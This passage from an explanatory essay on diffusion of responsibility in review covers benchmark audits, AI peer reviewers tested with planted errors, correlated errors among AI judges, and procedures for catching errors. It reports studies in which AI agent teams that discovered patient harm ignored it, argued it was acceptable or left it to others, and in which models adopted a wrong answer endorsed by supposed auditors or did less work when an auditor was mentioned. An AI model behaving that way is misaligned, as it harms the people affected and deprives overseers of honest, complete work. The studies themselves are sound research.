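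The organizers knew about this gap and tried to close it by hiring students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full and by inviting the public to report errors. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the public program ran until 21 March 2025, and the organizers finalized the 2,500 questions on 3 April.

### The FutureHouse audit and the reply

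FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, then examined the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

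Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. They had more than one expert review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, let the question writers answer objections, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Counting any single expert's objection would have raised the rate to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure, so most of the gap between the two audits may come from how they combined reviewers' opinions. OpenAI had used the same single-objection rule for SWE-bench Verified, where it was expected to remove some good tasks.

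The reply has some merit. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. But people reading the benchmark's scores can't ask a question's author to defend it, and 18% is a lot of disputed answers. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set. None of the eight models in their main results table scored above 13.4%, so the disputed answers probably outnumber the questions that any of those models answered correctly.

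They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update as people reported errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 668 shouldn't be read as the number of questions with correct answers, because some revisions may have dealt with minor matters such as notation, and most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models.

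Even people who check carefully often disagree about these questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students examined answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. Two students examined each of 84 cases from Humanity's Last Exam and agreed on 60 (71%). In the other 24, one student blamed the benchmark and the other didn't, so a third person settled the case. Agreement may well be higher on ordinary questions, since these cases included only answers that the grader had marked wrong.

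This much disagreement suggests that a second expert can contribute something if both are asked to work out the answer. The original reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam weren't. Their instructions excused them from that decisive check, which is a simpler explanation than loafing or shared blind spots and fits the case better. More reviewers with the same five-minute limit would mainly have caught faults that are visible in five minutes.

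### OpenAI withdraws its own recommendation

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended that developers report scores on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because models seemed to have seen fewer of its solutions during training. OpenAI didn't report an audit of the new benchmark's tests.

Later that year it carried one out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter compared the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and picked out 286 that might be faulty. OpenAI then checked these in two ways. AI agents ran tests and inspected the code for each task, and then a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. They had to form their own judgment before reading the filter's analysis, to guard against the kind of priming seen in hospital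 double checks.

The researcher and the agents judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Both groups reviewed only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so they could not have found faults in the other 445. Aggarwal and Hu's judges checked every public task, but only for overly strict tests, and flagged 35%.

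OpenAI corrected its advice rather than a particular score, but the error still affects how to read the published scores. OpenAI notes that the best result on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests may have been too weak to fail it, or it may have guessed or memorized a detail that the instructions left out. A high score is therefore no evidence that the tasks are sound, and checking only the tasks that models fail would miss some of the broken ones.

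## Do AI reviewers and teams of AI agents have the same problem?

An AI model can review a paper for a few cents, so a company could have ten models read everything it publishes. Models that work separately and aren't told about one another can't leave the checking to the others. But tests with planted errors show that they still miss the same ones. Agents that divide up a job may also miss a problem because each treats it as outside its own part.

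### Eleven AI reviewers and 100 planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Some were false statements, and others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Nine model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

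The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest, Reviewer3, found 30. Pooling the results helped a great deal, because the eleven systems together found 93 errors, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed.

It would have helped even more if the misses had been independent. With a different detection rate for each system, the pooled-detection formula gives this chance that all eleven miss an error:

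(1 − 0.71) × (1 − 0.66) × … × (1 − 0.30) = 0.00015

At that rate, the eleven systems together would have missed an average of about 0.015 of the 100 errors. They should almost always have found every error, but they missed seven.

Some of the eleven systems were closely related, such as GPT-5.5 with and without extended reasoning, so it's no surprise that they missed the same errors. But systems from different companies did too. If the best system from each of the five companies had missed errors independently, all five would have missed about two of the same errors. They actually missed at least seven, because all eleven systems missed the same seven.

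The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. One paper had lost its disclosures about pre-registration (recording a research plan before collecting the data) and its statement that it reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers picked their most favorable results. The remaining text contained nothing wrong, so a reviewer had to know what should have been there. Litvak did not give the papers to human reviewers, who might have missed the same deletions.

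Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeat runs found no further errors. Unlike the misses in Li and colleagues' letter search, almost all of these models' misses apparently recurred on each run, at least at the settings Litvak used. Ten copies of one model may therefore find little more than one copy does.

The reviews contained 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, and fewer than one in five were needed to identify the planted errors. The rest may have been false alarms or may have pointed out real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. The detection rates also depend on how subtle the planted errors were. The systems found Litvak's first set so easily that he had to write harder ones.

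### Six models in the same reviewing software

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got a similar result in other fields. They planted errors in papers on subjects from econometrics to genomics, and had six models review 24 of the papers using the same software. The best model found 71.6% of the errors, and all six together found 83.3%. Six independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found 99.3%, and the best two of them would have found 91%.

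Shared blind spots may not explain the whole shortfall, because the models may have been right not to flag some of the planted errors they all missed. An AI model wrote these errors, and when Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 by hand, they judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. If the same proportions hold for the rest, 17.5% of the planted errors were not clearly errors, about as many as the 16.7% that no model found.

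A human reviewer may add more to a group of AI reviewers than another model would. On 70 conference papers, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both people and AI systems, 9 from people only, and 15 from AI only. People wrote 80% of the comments on novelty and other whole-paper issues, while AI systems wrote most of the comments on experiments and mathematics. However, a comment on a paragraph doesn't necessarily identify an error in it.

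Nguyen and colleagues also put a reviewing tool online for anyone to use. Users rated only 2.5% of its comments and disliked 41% of those they rated. When an AI model sorted the disliked comments by reason, false alarms were the most common.

### Subtle errors and unopened citations

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They tested twelve reviewing systems. The table gives average detection rates, leaving out two small specialized models that found almost nothing.

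| Field and type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Astrophysics: numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Astrophysics: mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Astrophysics: general | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| Machine learning: citations | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Machine learning: numbers | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Machine learning: mathematics | 55% | 59% | 64% |
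| Machine learning: general | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were easier to find, but the systems still missed many of them. Among general errors, though, the systems found more of the subtle ones, such as typos, than of the blatant ones, such as results that didn't match the methods. This may be because a typo is visible in a single line, whereas spotting a mismatch requires comparing two sections. Each figure is based on about 15 errors, so the difference could also be chance.

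In astrophysics, the systems missed three-quarters of even the blatant citation errors, such as stating the opposite of what a source had concluded. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, a reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to retrieve the papers it checks. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning its lead disappeared, probably because the models had learned much of that literature in training. Human reviewers at NeurIPS had also let through references that anyone could have looked up.

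Instructions also made a large difference. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors and wrote no programs to check the calculations. With detailed instructions, it found 61% and wrote 21 programs. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models on 145 planted errors and found that a one-sentence instruction to cross-check claims raised detection from 12% to 22%. An AI reviewer can therefore check much less than it is able to even when it has no colleagues to rely on. This might look like loafing in a person, but better instructions reduced the problem in both tests.

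#### How much two reviewers overlap

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how far different systems found the same errors in the astrophysics papers. Suppose two reviewers find shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and r is the correlation between their results, where 0 means independent. The share that both miss is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 61.0%. The correlation between which errors they found was 0.27, so together they missed about 17.5%, compared with 11.5% if they had been independent. On numerical errors the correlation was only 0.04, and together they missed only about 2%. Across all pairs of systems compared, the correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54.

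So a second AI reviewer can be well worth having, particularly if it works differently. False alarms were fairly rare on the unaltered papers, where a panel of AI models and automatic checks judged fewer than 10% of comments to be clearly false for most systems. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable. The panel rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

### Different models, same wrong answers

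Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

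Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. A company that replaces two mediocre AI reviewers with two excellent ones will probably catch more errors, but the second may catch fewer additional errors than its own detection rate suggests.

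The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the chance that both miss the same error. People might also agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, because some wrong options are tempting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

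Developers often use several models to judge whether another model's output is correct, and then take a vote. The judges' shared errors make their agreement less informative than it looks. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair has a correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect that on less than one item in the whole set. Even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and using different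 model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

Voting can do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the models often outvoted a correct answer.

Litvak's reviewers did much better together than the best one did alone because he counted an error as found if any system reported it. If he had required a majority, he would have lost any error that only Refine.ink reported. But if another AI model then sorts the reports, it may have the same blind spots as the models that missed the error.

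### One manager and eight coders

In the tests so far, each reviewer received the whole paper. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents divide a job. It compared one agent with a team of nine on the same programming task, with all agents running on the same model. The team's manager agent split the task into eight parts and assigned each to a coder agent. The coders worked on shared files but couldn't message one another.

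One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough for at most half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to choose where to compromise, and the safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases their program caught.

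Teams generally chose less safety than single agents. The team's average score was 59 points lower than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but only about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how many points each arrangement scored above the ordinary team. The last column comes from a second task, recommending news articles.

| Model | Sepsis: single agent | Sepsis: team with a safety lead | Sepsis: team with a lead and a specification | News: single agent |
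|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 | 14 |

More capable models had larger gaps on the sepsis task, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from how its model behaves on its own, or even from how the team behaved on another task.

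#### Testing, discovery and repair

A single agent builds the whole program, so it has an obvious reason to run it and look at the results. A coder on a team can finish one-eighth of the program without seeing it send a dying patient home. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that discovered the harm ignored it, argued that it was acceptable, or left it to another agent.

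The measure favored the teams, because a run counted as tested if any of the nine agents had tested the program. If a single agent tests 90% of the time, nine independent agents would do worse only if each tested less than about 23% of the time. Like the pair facing the skinny attacker, these teams fell below the break-even point.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method for comparing runs that are alike in some respects, to see how much of the gap these behaviors accounted for. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points when the comparison was between runs that were alike in whether an agent had tested the program. Adding discovery cut it to 16.8, and adding attempted repairs cut it to 3.9. Together the three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap.

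This fits diffusion of responsibility, but it doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they only observed which ones tested and repaired the program. Attempting a repair is also very close to the outcome, since an agent that tries to catch more sepsis cases will tend to catch more. The model that read the records also had each run's final score beforehand, although it had to support its findings with quotations.

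The agents may also have been following their instructions. Developers train models to do this, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can cause harm too. Each coder had a separate assignment that didn't include checking the whole, unlike Darley and Latané's bystanders, who all faced the same emergency. The experiment went straight from one agent to nine, so it can't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of dividing the work.

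#### Mutual review and a safety lead

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. A coder couldn't finish without approval. Even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system, teams did not consistently match the single agent. A group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

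Review by a separate agent can work well on other kinds of tasks. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), adding a critic agent raised scores by 5.9 to 9.5 points on one coding benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another. The best method of having the main agent recheck its own work gained 6.0 and 6.2 points and was more expensive. In two examples, the critic ran a case that the main agent had overlooked and reported a specific failure for it to fix. Solutions to the benchmark tasks could be marked right or wrong automatically, whereas the reviewers in the sepsis experiment were approving parts of a program whose main fault was a questionable compromise.

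The sepsis teams did best when one coder was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and free to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety was not enough. Meta found something similar when it assigned a specific person to a code review that had gone to a whole team.

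The lead and the specification seem to have helped in different ways. Teams with a lead tested and repaired their programs more often. A specification alone hardly changed how often teams did this, but teams that had one made more cautious choices and scored somewhat higher. When it had both, Mythos Preview's team scored 25 points above a single agent. A higher safety score isn't necessarily better, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly and cost $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted teams to score between an ordinary single agent and one whose instructions stressed its responsibility for safety, and teams with both a lead and a specification scored near the top of that range.

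The evidence from the second task is weaker. The agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation, and the most popular articles were mostly false. Single agents averaged 12.4 points higher than teams on safety, but testing, discovery and repair accounted for only 16% of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Adding a safety lead alone raised teams' safety scores by 1.5 points on average, which could be chance, while adding both a lead and a specification raised them by 8.5. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task, so they had fewer chances to ignore it.

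In a third set of tests, larger teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Claude Opus 4.1 teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller for most other models.

All of these agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. Both programming tasks also made the agents choose between safety and profit. That is more like deciding whether to delay a launch over a known problem than like looking for a wrong label in a figure.

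### Models that go along with a wrong answer

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use the term "bystander effect" for a different problem. They gave three models a puzzle that required linking three facts in a long computer log to find an identification number. Every prompt also contained a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess. In some versions, they told the models that other AI models would check the answer, though these auditors did not exist. When they mentioned two or more auditors, they added that the auditors had unanimously agreed on the wrong number.

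Shehata and Li embedded the puzzles in text from three benchmarks but did not use the benchmarks' own questions. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when the text came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

| Auditors mentioned | Their stated view | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| One | None | 96% | 95% | 100% |
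| Two | Wrong answer | 43% | 59% | 100% |
| Three | Wrong answer | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Five | Wrong answer | 53% | 76% | 100% |

This is mostly conformity, which means giving an answer because others have given it, although Shehata and Li call it a bystander effect and compare it to social loafing. Mentioning one auditor reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 100% to 96%, and the drop should have been larger if the model had been leaving the work to the auditors. Accuracy collapsed when the prompt stated that the auditors had endorsed a wrong answer. It then rose slightly as the number of auditors increased from two to five, whereas diffusion of responsibility would predict a further fall.

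GPT-5.4's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. On text from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, with five auditors, it still cited much of the evidence for the correct number (scoring 3.56 out of 5), but its final answer was right only 37% of the time. It had apparently often done the work and then reported the auditors' answer anyway. Its reasoning on the GAIA puzzles is less informative because it wrote little down even when it worked alone and got every puzzle right.

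One result looks more like reduced effort. On text from the third benchmark, Multi-Challenge, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single auditor with no stated view. It adopted the wrong number in only 7% of these cases, so most of its errors didn't come from conforming. In the other eight combinations of model and benchmark, mentioning a single auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

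Conformity could still spoil a review in which AI models see each other's conclusions. A model that has found an error may approve the paper if it sees that two others have. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong number, so the risk depends on the model. Testing for loafing would require varying how many others a model is told will check its work, without revealing their opinions. Shehata and Li did this with one auditor but not with several.

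## How to design a review that catches errors

To publish fewer errors, a company has to decide who checks what, in what order, and how to find out whether the checking works. The evidence supports a six-step procedure, but the support is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Six steps, from assignment to final file

1. Name one owner for each check. The list might include "every score matches the raw results" and "every example output is medically correct", each with one person's name beside it. At Meta, reviews moved faster when software assigned a person as well as a team, and teams of AI agents wrote safer programs when one agent was the safety lead and the manager wrote a specification. This is good evidence that owners get neglected work started. Whether a human owner also finds more errors is less certain.

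2. Have reviewers work separately and hand in written lists before they discuss anything. In some experiments, second checkers did less when they could see a reliable partner's work. In the mammogram task, blinded and open pairs did about equally well. The support is moderate, but blinding costs almost nothing.

3. Promise individual feedback, and give it. People in the chemical plant experiments who expected to learn how each of them had done loafed less or not at all. These were short laboratory sessions, mostly with students. A signature is no substitute, since peer reviewers who signed their reports found no more errors than anonymous ones.

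4. Give different reviewers different checks. Adding a statistician improved medical manuscripts at one journal. The evidence from software inspection is mixed.

5. Have one person read the whole document. Otherwise nobody may notice when two distant sections disagree. This step rests mainly on reasoning, although code reviewers' trouble with security defects that require understanding a larger part of a program points the same way.

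6. Check the final file after the last edit. The support is a single case, the GPT-5 slides, and Sam Altman's explanation of it. But comparing two versions of a file takes minutes, so the step doesn't need much evidence.

### Giving each reader something to make

In perspective-based reading, a technique from software engineering, each reviewer takes the position of someone who will use the document and produces something that person would need. This is more specific than telling reviewers to "look for different things," which leaves them to work out how.

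*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) applied this to requirements documents, which describe what a program has to do. One reader acted as a tester and wrote a test for every requirement, another acted as a developer and drafted a design, and a third acted as a user and wrote a manual. Each also answered set questions. The tester's included whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result. Someone who has to write a test for a cash machine's withdrawal limit will probably notice if the requirement leaves out the amount, which is easy to miss when skimming.

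Professional developers who worked on NASA software took part, 12 in a pilot and 14 in the main run. On the first day they reviewed two documents in their usual way. On the second day they learned one of the three perspectives and used it to review two more. Each document contained 15 to 29 planted errors. Everyone worked alone, and Basili and colleagues then combined the results into every possible team of three. Teams that used the technique had one reader from each perspective.

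| Run and type of document | Teams using their usual method | Teams with assigned perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| Main run, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| Main run, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Most of the teams' gain seems to have come from individual readers finding more errors, although the technique was supposed to work by making readers find different ones. In the main run, individual readers' detection rate on the general documents rose from 24.6% to 32.1%. The pooled-detection formula gives 57% for three readers at the lower rate and 69% at the higher one. Better individual reading would therefore account for almost 12 of the 14 percentage points that the teams gained, leaving two or three for reduced overlap in the errors readers found.

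*Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested the assumption by having 30 students, ten per perspective, review two of the same documents. It found no significant difference in which errors the three groups found. A simulation suggested that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences.

Even the individual gain is uncertain. Everyone used the new technique on the second day, so practice may explain some of the improvement, as Basili and colleagues acknowledge. Shape of Code's blog post *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015) reanalyzed the original data and found that the type of document and the order in which people read the documents predicted how many errors they found, while the reading technique made no noticeable difference.

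Other experiments mostly support giving readers a procedure to follow. Regnell and colleagues list eight that compared such procedures with checklists or unguided reading. Five favored the procedures, two found no benefit and one was inconclusive. In one of the eight, readers whose procedures targeted particular types of error found more of those errors and no fewer of the others, while a plain checklist did no better than unguided reading. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) cites further experiments that favor guided reading.

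This suggests giving reviewers of a showcase paper different evidence, since different viewpoints on the same text may not be enough. Someone reading as a journalist and someone reading as a customer will both miss a score copied from the wrong row. A reviewer who has to rebuild the results table from the model's raw outputs will probably notice it. Another reviewer could try to write instructions for rerunning the evaluation using only the paper. This might expose missing information, the one kind of error that all of Litvak's AI reviewers overlooked.

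### Checks that software can do

Some checks are too dull for people to do reliably but simple enough for a program. A script can draw every chart from the score file, so nobody sets a bar's height by hand. A second script can compare the bars in the finished slides with their labels. Either would have prevented the misdrawn bars in the GPT-5 launch.

A program can also look up every reference and confirm that the title, authors and year belong to a real publication. A sample report from Scienceverse, which checks papers automatically, flags cited papers that appear in a database of retractions, citations missing from the reference list, and data links that readers can't open.

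Such checks only show that one thing matches another. A real reference may not support the sentence that cites it, and a chart can accurately show a wrong number. Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes an influential 2010 paper on national debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. A key calculation in their spreadsheet included only 15 of the 20 countries they had meant to use. Any chart redrawn from that spreadsheet would have matched it. Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, discovered the omission three years later when he tried to reproduce the results for a class.

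Somebody has to start from the raw results and recalculate. The department of Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack has a consultant who does this, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Researchers hand over their data, code and draft, and the consultant tries to reproduce what they did.

### Measuring a review with planted errors

A company can measure each reviewer's detection rate by having someone outside the review plant errors in the reviewers' copy of a paper and count how many each reviewer reports. Airports do something similar, called threat image projection. As Cymek explains, the X-ray system inserts fake images of weapons and other threats among the real baggage scans to make screeners better at detecting real threats, which are extremely rare. Because the airport has a record of the fakes, it can also calculate how many each screener catches.

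In laboratory experiments by Wolfe's team and by Chen and Howe, adding extra targets helped people find the real ones but also raised false alarms. Neither experiment took place at a working checkpoint, so the benefit there could be larger or smaller. More false alarms are a serious drawback when each one means searching a passenger's bag, but they matter less in a document review, where an author can often answer a mistaken objection in a minute.

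A few planted errors give only a rough measurement. If a reviewer's true detection rate is 60%, the result from ten planted errors will typically be off by about

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

With 100 errors spread over ten papers, the variation due to chance falls to about 5 points. A manager who ranks reviewers on one paper would mostly be measuring luck, but several months of results could show whether a new procedure works better than the old one.

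Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and report six real errors in the same paper. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the paper had about ten real errors, and about four remain. Litvak suggests making this correction separately for each type of error. If AI reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors of one type, the estimated total for that type is ten times the number they found. He points out that this fails for types that no reviewer ever catches, because there is nothing to multiply.

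### Estimating what remains from the overlap

Capture–recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Regnell and colleagues describe how software inspectors apply the same method to the overlap between reviewers' lists of errors.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If so, the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, which must be about 20. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors with m in common, the estimated total is

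N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In this example, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain unfound. With lists this short, the estimate is unstable. If only 5 errors had been on both lists, the estimate would be 24 errors with 7 unfound. With 7 on both lists, it would be about 17 with 2 unfound.

A worse problem is that the calculation assumes independent reviewers. Correlated misses make it too low, because when both people find the same easy errors their lists overlap a great deal, and a large overlap looks like thoroughness. Take a paper with 40 errors, half of which each reviewer finds 60% of the time and half only 10% of the time. On average each finds 14, and they have 7.4 in common:

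14 × 14 / 7.4 = 26.5

Together they have found 20.6 different errors, so the formula gives about 6 remaining, but 19.4 actually remain. The estimate leaves out any errors that neither reviewer can see, because those never appear on either list.

The bias shows up in real reviews too. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, two AI reviewers found 70.6% and 61.0% of the planted errors. They overlapped on 49.1%, so together they found 82.5%. Capture–recapture would have put the total at 0.706 × 0.610 / 0.491, or 88% of the true number. By that estimate, about 5% remained to be found, but the pair had actually missed 17.5%.

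Reviewers with different duties create the opposite error. If one checks charts and the other checks medical terms, they may find none of the same errors, and the formula then divides by zero. The method therefore suits two people who have done the same check separately. Even then, the company should treat the estimate of unfound errors as a minimum, so an estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop looking.

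### When to stop adding reviewers

Another reviewer is worth having if the expected loss avoided is greater than the time spent. Let R be the number of errors that remain, d the share of those that the next reviewer would find, and L the average loss, in hours, from publishing one. If the reviewer needs T hours to read the paper and other people need F hours to deal with that reviewer's false alarms, add the reviewer when

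R × d × L > T + F

Suppose two errors remain, each would lose the company 40 hours, and the next reviewer would find 25% of them. That reviewer would save 20 hours on average, which justifies spending 6 hours on reading and 2 on false alarms. An average of 1.5 errors would then remain, most of them hard to find, and another reviewer of the same kind would find perhaps 10% of them. That would save 6 hours for 8 hours of work, so the company should stop, or look for a different kind of reviewer who is more likely to find the remaining errors.

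The easiest mistake is to set d to the reviewer's ordinary detection rate. Someone who finds 60% of errors when working alone may find only 10% of those that three similar colleagues have missed. To measure d, the company can plant errors, take the ones that every other reviewer missed, and calculate the share that the last reviewer caught.

L is harder to estimate because it includes much more than the time needed to correct a file. *ERЯOR*, an abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues about their own error-hunting project, lists losses that a full accounting of scientific errors would include, such as further grants spent on research that builds on a flawed result and better ideas that nobody pursued meanwhile. An AI developer might count customers who chose a model because of a wrong score. The developer could also use separate values of L for a typo and an invented body part, since a single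 average would justify too much checking for typos and too little for invented body parts.

### Twelve signatures or four duties

Suppose a company asks twelve people to approve each showcase paper, and each spends an hour reading it. It could spend the same twelve hours on four people with three hours each:

- An engineer who did not run the model evaluation recalculates every score from the raw outputs and runs the scripts that redraw the charts.
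- An evaluation specialist inspects a sample of the questions, the answer key and the grading, including answers marked right as well as those marked wrong.
- An expert in the paper's subject reads every example output word by word. For a head CT report, this means a neurologist or a neuroradiologist.
- An editor reads from the first page to the last, looking for contradictions and missing information. After the final edit, the editor compares the file with the version that the others approved and sends each change to the owner of the relevant check.

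All the numbers in the table are assumed. The paper contains 20 errors, five of each type, and the twelve people miss errors independently.

| Type of error | Each of the twelve finds | The twelve together find | The owner finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and charts that don't match the raw results | 4% | 39% | 70% |
| Faulty questions or grading | 2% | 22% | 70% |
| Mistakes about the subject | 5% | 46% | 70% |
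| Contradictions and omissions | 10% | 72% | 70% |
| Errors found, out of 20 | | 8.9 | 14 |

The twelve reviewers do slightly better on contradictions, which anyone can notice by reading. They do much worse on errors that require opening the raw data or examining the test, because they are unlikely to find any in an hour with the finished paper.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If each of the twelve reviewers were twice as likely to find every type of error, together they would find 13.3 errors, nearly as many as the four owners. The owners would lose their advantage if they found fewer than about 45% of the errors assigned to them. But the table favors the twelve because it treats their misses as independent and leaves out anything an owner notices outside their own duty.

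The other eight people can still read the paper and send comments. The company simply shouldn't count their approval as a check.

### Four objections

Named owners could become scapegoats, especially if they have no time to do the check and no power to delay publication. An owner should be able to hold back the part they are responsible for. Poldrack told The Transmitter that when people in his laboratory make an error, they present it to the group and discuss how they might have prevented it, without blame. People can still get individual feedback under this approach, since such feedback worked in the chemical plant experiments without any threat of punishment.

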